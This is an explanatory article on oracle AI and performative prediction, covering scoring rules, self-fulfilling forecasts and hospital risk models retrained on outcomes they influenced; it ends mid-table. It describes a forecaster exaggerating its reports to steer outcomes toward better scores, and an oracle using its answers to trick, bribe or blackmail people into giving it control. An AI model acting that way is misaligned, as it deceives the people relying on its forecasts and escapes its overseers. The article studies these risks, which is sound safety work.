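# Oracle AI scored for accuracy: when a question-answering system acts like an agent

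## What an oracle AI is, and when an answer counts as an action

An oracle AI is a system whose only output is answers to questions, usually predictions. Someone asks what a share will cost next month, or how likely a drug is to pass its trial, and the system replies with a number or some text. It doesn't place orders or run machines. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the idea its standard early treatment in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They started from the concern that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power to steer the future toward those goals, and that a general solution to this problem had proved harder than expected. So they examined a narrower approach, an AI that does nothing except answer questions, and found that even this raised considerable difficulties.

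A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, compares the oracle with two more dangerous designs: the "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. By comparison, the oracle itself seems harmless, though its owners might use its answers for selfish or destructive ends, and some answers might be dangerous to know.

That hope rests on two claims. The first is that an oracle has no means of changing the world, because it has no tools, money or hands. The second is that it has no motive to, because a system that only reports what it believes gains nothing from the world turning out one way or another. Researchers still build on the claim about motive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on the difference between predicting what agents will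 do and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence what happens.

The claim about means is the weaker of the two. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, grant that engineers might seal an oracle off so perfectly that only its answers leave the box, but observe that a sufficiently skilled system could use those answers to trick, bribe or blackmail the people outside into giving it more control. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) accepts that isolation guarantees little if the system's goals conflict with its users', and adds that a difficulty arises even without such a conflict, because advice changes the outcomes it was meant to inform.

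Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle determined to escape. But an oracle can have a stake in events under much weaker assumptions. It is enough that people act on its answers and somebody then scores those answers for accuracy.

### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The most familiar is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

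Take an event that has probability 0.7 whatever anyone says about it, and let p be the forecast. With probability 0.7 the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)². With probability 0.3 it fails to happen and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is therefore

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero only at p = 0.7, which leaves an expected penalty of 0.21. A forecaster who exaggerates to 0.9 or hedges at 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.25, and one who claims certainty expects 0.30. The same algebra works for any probability q, with a minimum expected penalty of q(1 − q). *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives the example of q = 0.6, where an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on the fact that honest forecasts minimize the expected penalty. It contrasts this with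 trading profit, which a forecaster can increase by betting aggressively on near-certain events without predicting any better.

The proviso in the definition is easy to forget because of where proper scoring rules came from. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), they began in meteorology, where the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. Economics and other fields then adopted them as a way to get people to state their beliefs, and they suit an oracle for the same reason. Machine learning already uses one on a vast scale. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that the loss developers minimise when they train a language model to predict text is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed.

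In the general formula, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), the first term measures the forecaster's error. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and equals 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a 90 per cent chance and 0 for a certainty. If q is fixed, the forecaster cannot change the second term and can improve the score only by reporting q. If the forecast can change q, it can also change the second term, which is the lowest expected score the forecaster can get.

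### When the forecast moves the outcome

Suppose that a ticket site publishes the probability that a concert will sell out. If the site published nothing, the chance would be 0.5. But a high number makes some buyers hurry and a low one lets them wait, so that the chance of a sell-out after the site has announced p is

f(p) = 0.42 + 0.4p.

The reaction function f gives the probability of an event after the forecast p is announced. A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts.

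The site's private estimate of 0.5 was correct, but publishing it makes it wrong by raising the chance to f(0.5) = 0.62. If the site then announces 0.62, the chance rises to 0.668. Announcing 0.668 raises it to about 0.687. Each correction is smaller than the last, and the forecasts approach 0.7, which needs no correction because f(0.7) = 0.7. A forecast with f(p) = p is a self-consistent prediction, meaning that it is still correct after it is announced. It is also called a fixed point, or described as self-fulfilling or performatively stable.

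Economists once disputed whether such a forecast must exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the dispute to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, since any authoritative forecast would set off activity that altered the result. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, working on prices, and Herbert Simon, working on elections, showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the reaction function is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. For a single number, the argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal, and any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch it.

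Even when a self-consistent prediction exists, it may not be the only one. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, with readers who withdraw their money when the forecast alarms them. Given how readers react, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if printed. Accuracy gives no reason to choose among them, though the difference between 0.1 and 0.9 matters greatly to the bank's customers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this freedom to choose as the real danger, since a capable system could learn to use it to favour outcomes that suit it. A self-consistent forecast may also not be useful. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives simple cases in which predictions match the resulting probabilities exactly but explain none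 of the variation in outcomes.

### The oracle as a reinforcement-learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training makes it more likely to take actions that earn more reward. An episode is the period over which its rewards are counted together. An oracle with a score fits this scheme, with the question as the situation, the answer as the action and the score as the reward.

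| Reinforcement learning | Oracle | Ticket site |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Question | Will this concert sell out? |
| Action | Answer | The published probability |
| Reward | Score | The Brier score, with its sign reversed, once sales close |
| Episode | One question, from asking to scoring | One concert |

A question-answering system matches an agent in more than labels when its answer affects the outcome and the outcome determines its score. Relabelling alone doesn't show this, since one could draw up the same kind of table for a weather forecaster. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) represents the question-answering system as a graph, with nodes for the system's decision and its reward, and arrows for causal influence. An arrow from the state of the world to the reward means the system has an incentive to influence the world, and an arrow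 from the answer to the state of the world means it is able to. The ordinary set-up has both arrows. In the paper's example, a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system receives its reward for a correct answer.

If either arrow is missing, the system resembles an agent in name only. Most machine learning lacks one of them, though usually not as a deliberate safety measure. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of supervised learning, where the correct answers in the training data come from a source that the system's own answers cannot affect. A classifier's output doesn't change whether a photograph shows a dog, and a system's guess doesn't change whether a proof passes an automatic checker. According to the paper, a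 system trained this way goes on answering after deployment *as if* its answers had no effect on events, even where they do. The link returns when the correct answers are collected after people have reacted to the system's answers, as when an online predictor of share prices takes its labels from a market where traders have already used its predictions.

The agent in such cases is a limited one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classes performative prediction as a special case of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In this special case, the environment has no memory and reacts to each new predictor as if it were the first. That makes the problem closer to a bandit problem, in which a gambler keeps choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs. There is one choice and one payoff,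 with no plan across several moves.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew of the change would have built it differently. A policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent either, but the process that trained it is. For an oracle, this shifts attention from the finished system to the whole process of asking, scoring and retraining.

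The test needs some care with forecasters, though. An honest ticket site would also change its number if buyers became less excitable, because the true probability would have changed. The test must distinguish an answer that changes because of what is now true from one that changes because of what the answer would bring about. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction.

### How an answer reaches the world

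Readers can act on the number itself, as the ticket buyers do. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions inflation forecasts that change what consumers do, and hence inflation, and mortality forecasts that change how people use healthcare. The reaction can also make the forecast wrong. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation service tells a crowd leaving a big event which road is fastest, and so many drivers take that road that it stops being the fastest.

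Sometimes an answer affects the outcome through one decision-maker, who picks an option because of it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give two examples. Some American school districts predict each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low predictions. A bank may charge more interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. Hudson studies a more explicit version, in which a decision-maker asks for a forecast under each available action and takes the action with the best forecast. A predictor that maximises accuracy can then score higher by steering the choice towards the action with the most predictable result.

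An oracle that replies in sentences has more ways to influence events than one that replies with a number. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true, and free to choose its wording, may well choose wording that makes the answer come true. People who ask about future risks want warnings that lead someone to prevent the harm, so the best answer is one that turns out to be wrong, which accuracy scoring penalises. Restricting an oracle to bare probabilities stops it from persuading people through text, but the number can still affect what they do.

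Finally, an oracle's answer can change the questions or data it receives later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a content recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Driving users away improves only later scores, so it matters only if the system's training or selection adds up scores over many questions, in which case an episode is no longer a single question. A myopic oracle chooses each answer only for that answer's score. Armstrong and O'Rourke require this in one of their designs because they fear that a series of individually harmless answers might add up to a dangerous one.

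None of these channels is a defect in itself. People consult an oracle to act on what they learn, as Heitzig insists, and a collision alarm that never changed anyone's driving would be useless. An answer's effect on the world becomes a problem when it helps determine which answer the oracle gives.

### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

Whether that happens depends on more than the scoring rule. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions that people conflate when they talk loosely about "incentives". An incentive for some behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

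At the ticket site, the predictor has an incentive to overstate the chance of a sell-out. The self-consistent forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, whereas announcing a certain sell-out raises the real chance to 0.82 and improves the expected score to 0.18. The announcement is less accurate, but it makes the event more predictable, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways a predictor can do well. It can fit the world as it stands, which they call learning, or push the world to where prediction is easier, which they call steering.

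We can't tell from the numbers alone whether a particular learner would discover this. If the site's developers fit their model to records of old concerts, whose buyers never saw its forecasts, overstatement doesn't raise the model's score in training and the incentive stays hidden. If they publish forecasts from many versions of the model and keep the versions with the best live scores, they may reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues found that one such selection method, population-based training, could do so in simple test problems. Even then, the model may not pursue the incentive, because steering is too hard to learn, because another way of raising the score works better, or by chance. The fact that an oracle has never steered is therefore weak evidence that it won't, since it may have had no way of learning to or may not have been capable enough yet. An oracle can also greatly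 affect events by accident, without any incentive to do so.

Developers rarely train a predictor by calculating how its forecasts change outcomes and adjusting it to exploit that effect. Hudson therefore lists four other ways a predictor could come to exploit it.

- **Search over answers.** A model that compares candidate answers by their expected score, whether its designers built in that search or it emerged in training, will favour answers whose effects improve the score.
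- **Selection other than gradient descent.** Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that reduce its error, but developers or markets may also choose among whole models, and they will tend to keep those whose forecasts made outcomes easier to predict.
- **Training not based on gradients.** Powerful models might come from some other kind of process altogether, to which reasoning about gradient descent would not apply.
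- **Generalisation from past data.** A model whose training data are all historical may carry its pursuit of a good score into a setting where it knows that its answers affect the outcome.

Hudson presents these as possibilities, and some are better supported than others. Experiments support selection, while the route through other training processes rests on little more than the possibility that methods may change. Generalisation weakens the hope that training on historical data keeps an oracle harmless. Such data guarantee that the model gained nothing from steering outcomes during training. But they don't determine whether it learned to aim at the truth or at a good score, because both aims produce the same answers as long as the answers don't affect outcomes.

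## A forecaster rewarded by a proper scoring rule when its forecast moves the outcome

The ticket site's forecaster scored better by announcing that a sell-out was certain than by giving the only forecast that would have stayed correct once announced. This result could be specific to those numbers or to the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues studied how general it is and how large the errors can get.

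In the model, a client wants honest probability forecasts from an expert, either a person or an AI system, and rewards the forecasts with a proper scoring rule. The expert, unlike the client, knows the reaction function f, which gives the event's probability f(p) after the expert announces p. The expert chooses the p with the highest expected score, taking this effect into account. Researchers call this score-maximising report performatively optimal.

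The expert need not be certain how readers will react. If their reaction depends on the weather, f(p) averages over the expert's beliefs about the weather. Because f(p) stands for what the expert believes once p is public, the expert still believes a self-consistent prediction after announcing it, so the prediction counts as honest. The paper's practical reason for this standard is that readers can rely on a forecast only if p and f(p) are close. If nothing limits the gap, readers learn very little from an announced 20 per cent.

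### One self-consistent forecast

At the original ticket site the best report lay at the very end of the scale. A slightly less excitable crowd moves it inwards, where the trade-off is easier to follow. Let

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7),

so that every ten points added to the forecast add three points to the real chance of a sell-out. The only self-consistent forecast is still 0.7.

Write d for p − 0.7, the distance between the report and the self-consistent forecast. The real chance is then 0.7 + 0.3d, and the report misses it by 0.7d. The expected Brier penalty is the squared error plus the uncertainty of the event, as before:

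(0.7d)² + (0.7 + 0.3d)(0.3 − 0.3d)
= 0.49d² + (0.21 − 0.12d − 0.09d²)
= 0.21 − 0.12d + 0.4d².

The derivative, −0.12 + 0.8d, is zero at d = 0.15, so a report of 0.85 gives the lowest expected penalty. With that report, the event has probability 0.745 and the expected penalty is 0.201, compared with 0.210 for the honest report of 0.70.

| Announced p | Real chance f(p) | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected penalty |
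|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.640 | 0.020 | 0.230 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.80 | 0.730 | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The squared error favours a report close to the true probability, but the uncertainty term also favours one that makes the event more predictable, which here means making a sell-out more likely.

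A forecaster can score better than the honest forecast of 0.70 by exaggerating slightly. Raising the report to 0.71 adds about 0.00005 to the squared error but reduces the uncertainty by about 0.0012, roughly 25 times as much. The added error grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the reduction in uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to it. The score is therefore best at 0.85, where raising the report further would add error as fast as it reduces uncertainty. At 1.00 the total added error equals the total reduction in uncertainty, so a forecast of certainty scores the same as the honest one.

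The incentive is always to move the report away from even odds. If the self-consistent forecast were 0.3 and the crowd reacted just as strongly, the best report would be 0.15, and the site would make an already doubtful concert less likely. At exactly 0.5, a small shift in either direction doesn't make the event more predictable, so the honest report is best. The distortion grows quickly as the forecast's influence increases. If the reaction function is linear with a slope of one half or more, the best report is 0 or 1 unless the self-consistent forecast is 0.5.

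The same thing happens under the logarithmic rule, where the site does best by announcing about 0.795, which leaves the real chance at about 0.729. The error is smaller, at 6.7 percentage points instead of the Brier score's 10.5. The logarithmic rule also never rewards a claim of certainty about an event that might not happen, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as an advantage.

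### Several self-consistent forecasts

The newspaper's bank-run forecast adds a choice of futures. In the paper's example, the probability of a run after the newspaper prints p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at the three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their expected penalty, p(1 − p), is 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. The Brier score therefore rules out 0.6, but it gives the same expected penalty whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

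A score-maximiser is not confined to honest forecasts, however. If the newspaper announces a certain run, the probability of one becomes

f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

The penalty for a forecast of 1 is one point if the run doesn't happen and zero if it does, so the expected penalty is 1 − 0.946 = 0.054, well below 0.09. A forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of f(0) = 0.081, which is also lower than the penalty for either honest forecast. The best reassuring forecast is about 0.03, with an expected penalty of about 0.078. A forecaster that cares only about its score therefore forecasts 1, which makes a run very likely.

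The forecaster's incentive favors a run because of a seemingly minor detail, the middle crossing's position at 0.6. If the crossing were at 0.4, the best report would be that a run is certain not to occur. The forecaster has no preference between a run and calm in themselves. It prefers predictable outcomes, and the shape of the public's reaction determines which of the two it favors.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of the point about the middle forecast. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest report earns the best expected score when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Under any such rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between others never scores best among them. So even if the client could hold an expert to honest forecasts, the expert would still have an incentive to pick an extreme one. They grant that a client should want more than honest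 forecasts, and that ideally a forecasting system would not consider influencing the world at all.

### When the best report is honest, and how far off it can be

Both examples use a reaction function chosen by hand. The paper shows in two steps that the problem is no milder in ordinary cases.

For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world in which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast but not the best report. The construction starts from a world where the event always happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces. Every forecast is self-consistent there, and some more extreme forecast scores better than the chosen one. The reaction function, which maps the announced probability to the actual one, is then tilted very slightly towards the chosen probability. This leaves the chosen forecast as the only self-consistent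 one, but the more extreme forecast is only slightly wrong and keeps nearly all its advantage.

The stronger result concerns typical worlds. For the Brier score, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives a compact rule for any best report strictly between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, that is, how far the real chance moves per point of forecast. In the ticket example, 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is the gap between 0.85 and 0.745. An honest report makes the left side zero. The right side is then zero only if the forecast has no influence at precisely that point or the honest probability is exactly one half. Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a smooth family that gives no exact value or slope a positive probability, then with probability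 one no report short of the extremes is both honest and score-maximising.

Forecasts that are "almost never honest" may still have errors too small to matter. The same formula gives the size of the errors. Under the Brier score, the error is at most half the slope, so if each one-point change in the forecast shifts the real chance by a tenth of a point, the forecast is never more than five percentage points off. Under the logarithmic rule, the error is at most about 0.22 times the slope.

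The general bound covers any number of outcomes and any smooth enough rule. It is easiest to read off a curve. For each probability q, plot the expected score of an expert who honestly reports q when q is true. For every proper rule this curve bends upwards. Its steepness measures what the expert gains by moving the world, and its curvature measures how hard the rule punishes misreporting. The error of the best report is at most

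(strength of influence) × (steepness) ÷ (curvature).

In other performative prediction problems, designers can shrink a similar bound by adding a penalty that smooths the predictor's answers. This does not work for a scoring rule, because the penalty would make honest reports suboptimal even for events that nobody can influence.

A forecast can also have a small error and a very large effect on the outcome. When the slope stays below 1, the best report lies within error ÷ (1 − slope) of the self-consistent forecast. In the ticket example this bound is 0.105 ÷ 0.7 = 0.15, which is the exact distance. As the slope approaches 1, the bound becomes too loose to be useful. The paper illustrates this with a world whose only self-consistent forecast is 0.8 and where, below that level, the real chance follows the forecast almost one for one: f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p. Under the Brier score the expert announces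 0. The event then has a probability of 2.4 per cent and the expected penalty is 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest 0.8. Anyone who audited the expert's record would find it accurate to within three points, but could not learn from it that the event would have been likely if the expert had announced 0.8.

### Changing the scoring rule

Since the bound depends on the ratio of steepness to curvature, a client might look for a rule that keeps this ratio small at every probability. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues give such a rule, using an exponential curve with steepness e^(Kp) and curvature K·e^(Kp). The ratio is then 1/K at every probability, so the client can make the error as small as desired by choosing a large enough K.

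For the ticket site, K = 30 reduces the error to 0.3/30, or one percentage point. The forecaster announces about 0.714 and the real chance is about 0.704. But the penalties become very uneven. With K = 30, the penalty for a misreport of any given size is about 150 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. For true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is about 26 billion. The paper observes that no client would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and that an AI model trained on such a rule might predict much worse where the penalties are small than where they are large.

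The paper proves that no choice of curve avoids this. Every rule with such a guarantee has uneven stakes, and the unevenness grows exponentially both as the permitted error shrinks and as the forecast's influence grows. This holds even for forecasts between one quarter and three quarters, away from the ends of the scale.

Another drawback of the exponential rule is that its curve rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it rewards an honest forecast of 0.9 far more than an honest forecast of 0.1. In the bank run example, the newspaper's forecaster, now nearly accurate, would settle on a high probability of a run. If the client instead labelled "no run" as the event, the forecaster would settle on a low probability of a run. A client who knows beforehand which outcome is better could exploit this, but the scoring rule would then be steering events and would no longer be a neutral test of accuracy.

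When there are three possible outcomes, as in an election with three candidates, no proper scoring rule, even an impractical one, can guarantee that the error in the forecaster's best report will be smaller than some limit above zero. This limit depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome, and when the influence is weak, the limit is proportional to its strength.

The reason is that a forecast over three outcomes can move sideways. The possible forecasts form a triangle, and the expected score for an honest report at each point can be drawn as height on a hilly map, with contour lines joining points of equal height. The proof picks a short, nearly straight stretch of contour and constructs a world in which moving the report along it shifts the true probabilities uphill. The expected score of a report on the contour depends only on the uphill part of the gap between report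 and truth, so the expert gains from the uphill shift and loses almost nothing from the sideways gap. With two outcomes, the possible forecasts lie on a line, so every lie has to move up or down the hill. The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that some world defeats each rule, but milder worlds may not.

### Random worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters that maximise the Brier score to see how large their errors typically are. With two possible outcomes and linear reaction functions, the worst error matched the theoretical upper bound for slopes up to one half. For steeper slopes the worst error fell, because reports cannot go below 0 or above 1, and because almost any report is accurate when the outcome's probability closely follows the report. Sizeable errors also occurred when the forecaster had little influence.

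They then generated 1,000 worlds with five outcomes. For each world, they drew five probability distributions at random and made the real distribution their average, weighted by the announced probabilities. For instance, announcing the third outcome with certainty produced the third distribution. Fifty-two runs failed to finish within two minutes, which left 948.

The mean inaccuracy, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and the real probabilities, was 0.100. A forecast that puts one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven too low has about that much error. In half the worlds, the inaccuracy was between 0.042 and 0.138. The mean distance between the announced probabilities and the self-consistent forecast was larger, at 0.152.

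The errors had a correlation of only about 0.31 with the strength of the forecaster's influence, and 0.41 with how lopsided the self-consistent forecast was. This fits the formula for two outcomes, in which influence does no harm at even odds and the most harm near certainty. It also makes it difficult to call a question safe just because the forecaster has little effect on the outcome.

These figures apply to worlds where only the forecast affects the outcome and the reaction is linear by construction. They show that substantial misreporting can occur without a contrived reaction function. They don't show how large the effect would be for share prices or elections, where nobody has measured f.

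### Audits, and scoring the error alone

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, lets the client audit the expert. The model starts from a true probability that holds before anyone forecasts. Under what Chan calls drift, the probability then moves part of the way towards the announcement, as when a forecast of high inflation leads people to buy early. Under reversion, an extreme announcement pushes the probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. An expert who is caught in an audit is penalized, and the chance of being caught rises with the distance between the announcement and the original probability.

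The ticket site is a case of drift, with an original probability of 0.7 that moves 30 per cent of the way towards the forecast. For the Brier score, Chan's formula for the best report becomes

0.7 + 0.12 ÷ (0.8 + s),

where s is the severity of the audit, combining how likely it is to catch a lie with what the lie then costs. Without audits this gives 0.85 again. A severity of 2 brings the report down to about 0.743, and a severity of 10 to about 0.711. It never reaches 0.7. Chan proves that no audit of this kind, however costly, makes any strictly proper rule fully honest except at even odds. The explanation is the one that defeated the honest forecast in the first place: the expected cost of an audit grows with the square of the lie, so a small enough lie still pays.

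Chan also numerically compared three standard proper rules, the Brier, logarithmic and spherical. Under drift, no rule kept forecasts closest to honest at every probability, and the ranking changed under reversion. A client who doesn't know how the public reacts to forecasts therefore cannot tell which rule is hardest to manipulate.

Chan's solution is to stop rewarding accuracy. The client pays the expert the same amount whatever the outcome and keeps the audits. The expert then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. It can affect its payment only through the audit, and it minimises the audit's cost by announcing the original probability.

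The scheme depends on an auditor who can tell how far the report is from the true probability, since an audit must become more likely as that distance grows. A client who could tell this would hardly need the forecast. Chan concedes this, and adds that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The salary also gives the expert no reason to find out the true probability.

Another difficulty is that the auditor enforces the original probability. Under drift, this is also the self-consistent forecast, but under reversion the two differ. Suppose a candidate has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Announcing 0.9 makes enough supporters complacent that the chance falls to about 0.64, so the forecast the auditor requires is badly wrong as soon as it appears. The self-consistent forecast, about 0.78, would have stayed correct after being announced, but the auditor would penalise it.

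*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) removes the need for an auditor. It begins with another impossibility result: if nothing restricts how a forecast affects the outcome, no non-constant scoring rule that judges the forecast by a single outcome can guarantee that it is correct. The paper instead scores only the squared error between the forecast and the true probability, leaving out the outcome's own uncertainty. The client doesn't know the true probability but can estimate this error from repeated outcomes.

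With two outcomes of the same forecast the estimate is very simple. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 or 0 according to whether the event happened on each occasion, and let the penalty be

(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

If both occasions are independent and have the same probability q, the expected penalty is exactly (p − q)². This no longer includes the term q(1 − q), which rewarded the forecaster for a predictable world. At the ticket site, the honest forecast of 0.70 now has an expected penalty of 0, and the manipulative forecast of 0.85 has one of 0.011. The penalty on a single pair is noisy and can be negative, but Boeken and colleagues point out that noise doesn't affect the incentive as long as the estimate is right on average.

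This looks like the most promising of the repairs, because it requires data, whereas Chan's requires an omniscient inspector. But the client needs at least two independent outcomes produced under the same published forecast, and these aren't always available. A ticket site might get them from a series of similar concerts, but an election happens once, and two banks in the same panic are not independent. The penalty also gives the forecaster no reason to prevent a bank run, even though it no longer gains from one, because forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have an expected penalty of zero.

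### From a score-maximiser to a trained system

All these results assume an expert who knows f and chooses the report with the best expected score. They don't show that training produces such an expert.

Knowing f is a substantial assumption. Forecasting 0.85 instead of 0.70 improves the average score by 0.009 per concert, while the score on any one concert varies by several tenths depending on whether the tickets sell out. A site that tried both policies would need around 6,000 concerts under each to distinguish the difference from chance at two standard errors. In the bank example, where influence is stronger, a few hundred forecasts each of 0.9 and 1.0 would be enough. Weak steering is therefore slow to discover by trial and error, though a system that can reason about how its readers will behave might not need any trials.

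Training methods also differ in whether they reward a forecaster for discovering that its forecast moves the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues model this as a game between the forecaster and a second player, whose best reply to any forecast p is f(p). If both choose at the same time, each taking the other's choice as given, they can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the reply, it chooses the forecast that maximises its score.

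Ordinary gradient descent on each outcome as it arrives resembles the simultaneous game, because it adjusts the forecast to improve the score while treating the outcome as fixed. At 0.70, no such adjustment would improve the score on average, so the updates don't push the forecast towards 0.85. This kind of retraining tends towards self-consistent forecasts. Policy gradients, which make a report more likely when it earned a good score, compare reports together with the outcomes that followed them, and so favour 0.85. A search over learning algorithms that keeps whichever accumulated the best score also favours 0.85, even if each algorithm treats the outcome as fixed in its own updates.

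The paper also warns, for both kinds, that a model trained with the right incentives may still pursue a different objective on new questions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* is similarly guarded. It holds that an oracle blind to every effect of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to make it more likely through training.

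## Hospital risk models and other predictors retrained on outcomes they influenced

Hospitals already use predictors that change what they predict. A risk model estimates a patient's chance of survival, doctors choose a treatment partly based on that estimate, and the treatment affects whether the patient lives. Developers usually fit the model to old records, and nobody rewards it for what happens after its predictions, so it has had no opportunity to learn to steer outcomes. Its forecasts can still make outcomes worse, and its measured accuracy may improve at the same time.

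### How a pessimistic forecast comes true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has always given radiotherapy to its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, and researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts lower survival for them and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited and still gives it to patients it doesn't help.

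Some invented figures show what happens to the model's accuracy. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The centre treats anyone whose forecast is above 0.5.

| | Before the model | After deployment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, slow-growing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
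| Forecast, fast-growing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Survivors, slow-growing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Medical researchers most often report the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It measures how well the model ranks patients, which researchers call discrimination. In the example, twenty more people die, and both the AUC and the Brier score improve. The forecast for fast-growing tumours is now wrong by twenty percentage points, but death in that group has become so much more predictable that the Brier score improves anyway. When the ticket site's forecaster exaggerated, its score also gained more from predictable outcomes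 than it lost from the error in its forecast, but in the hospital example nothing was aiming for the better score.

Calibration, the agreement between forecasts and actual frequencies, does get worse, since patients with a forecast of 0.4 now survive only 20 per cent of the time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after deployment, then either doctors treat the same patients as before or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. A useful model must therefore lose its calibration. The loss shows that the model had an effect, but not whether the effect was good. Retraining removes even this evidence, because the new model correctly predicts the deaths that the old one caused, as the last column of the table shows.

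The paper also describes when the AUC will hide harm. If a treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival and doctors give it only to patients with good forecasts, the AUC cannot fall after deployment, however well or badly the model ranked patients in the old data. Whether a rise means harm depends on how doctors assigned the treatment before deployment.

| Forecast outcome and policy | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
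|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; treat patients with good forecasts | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
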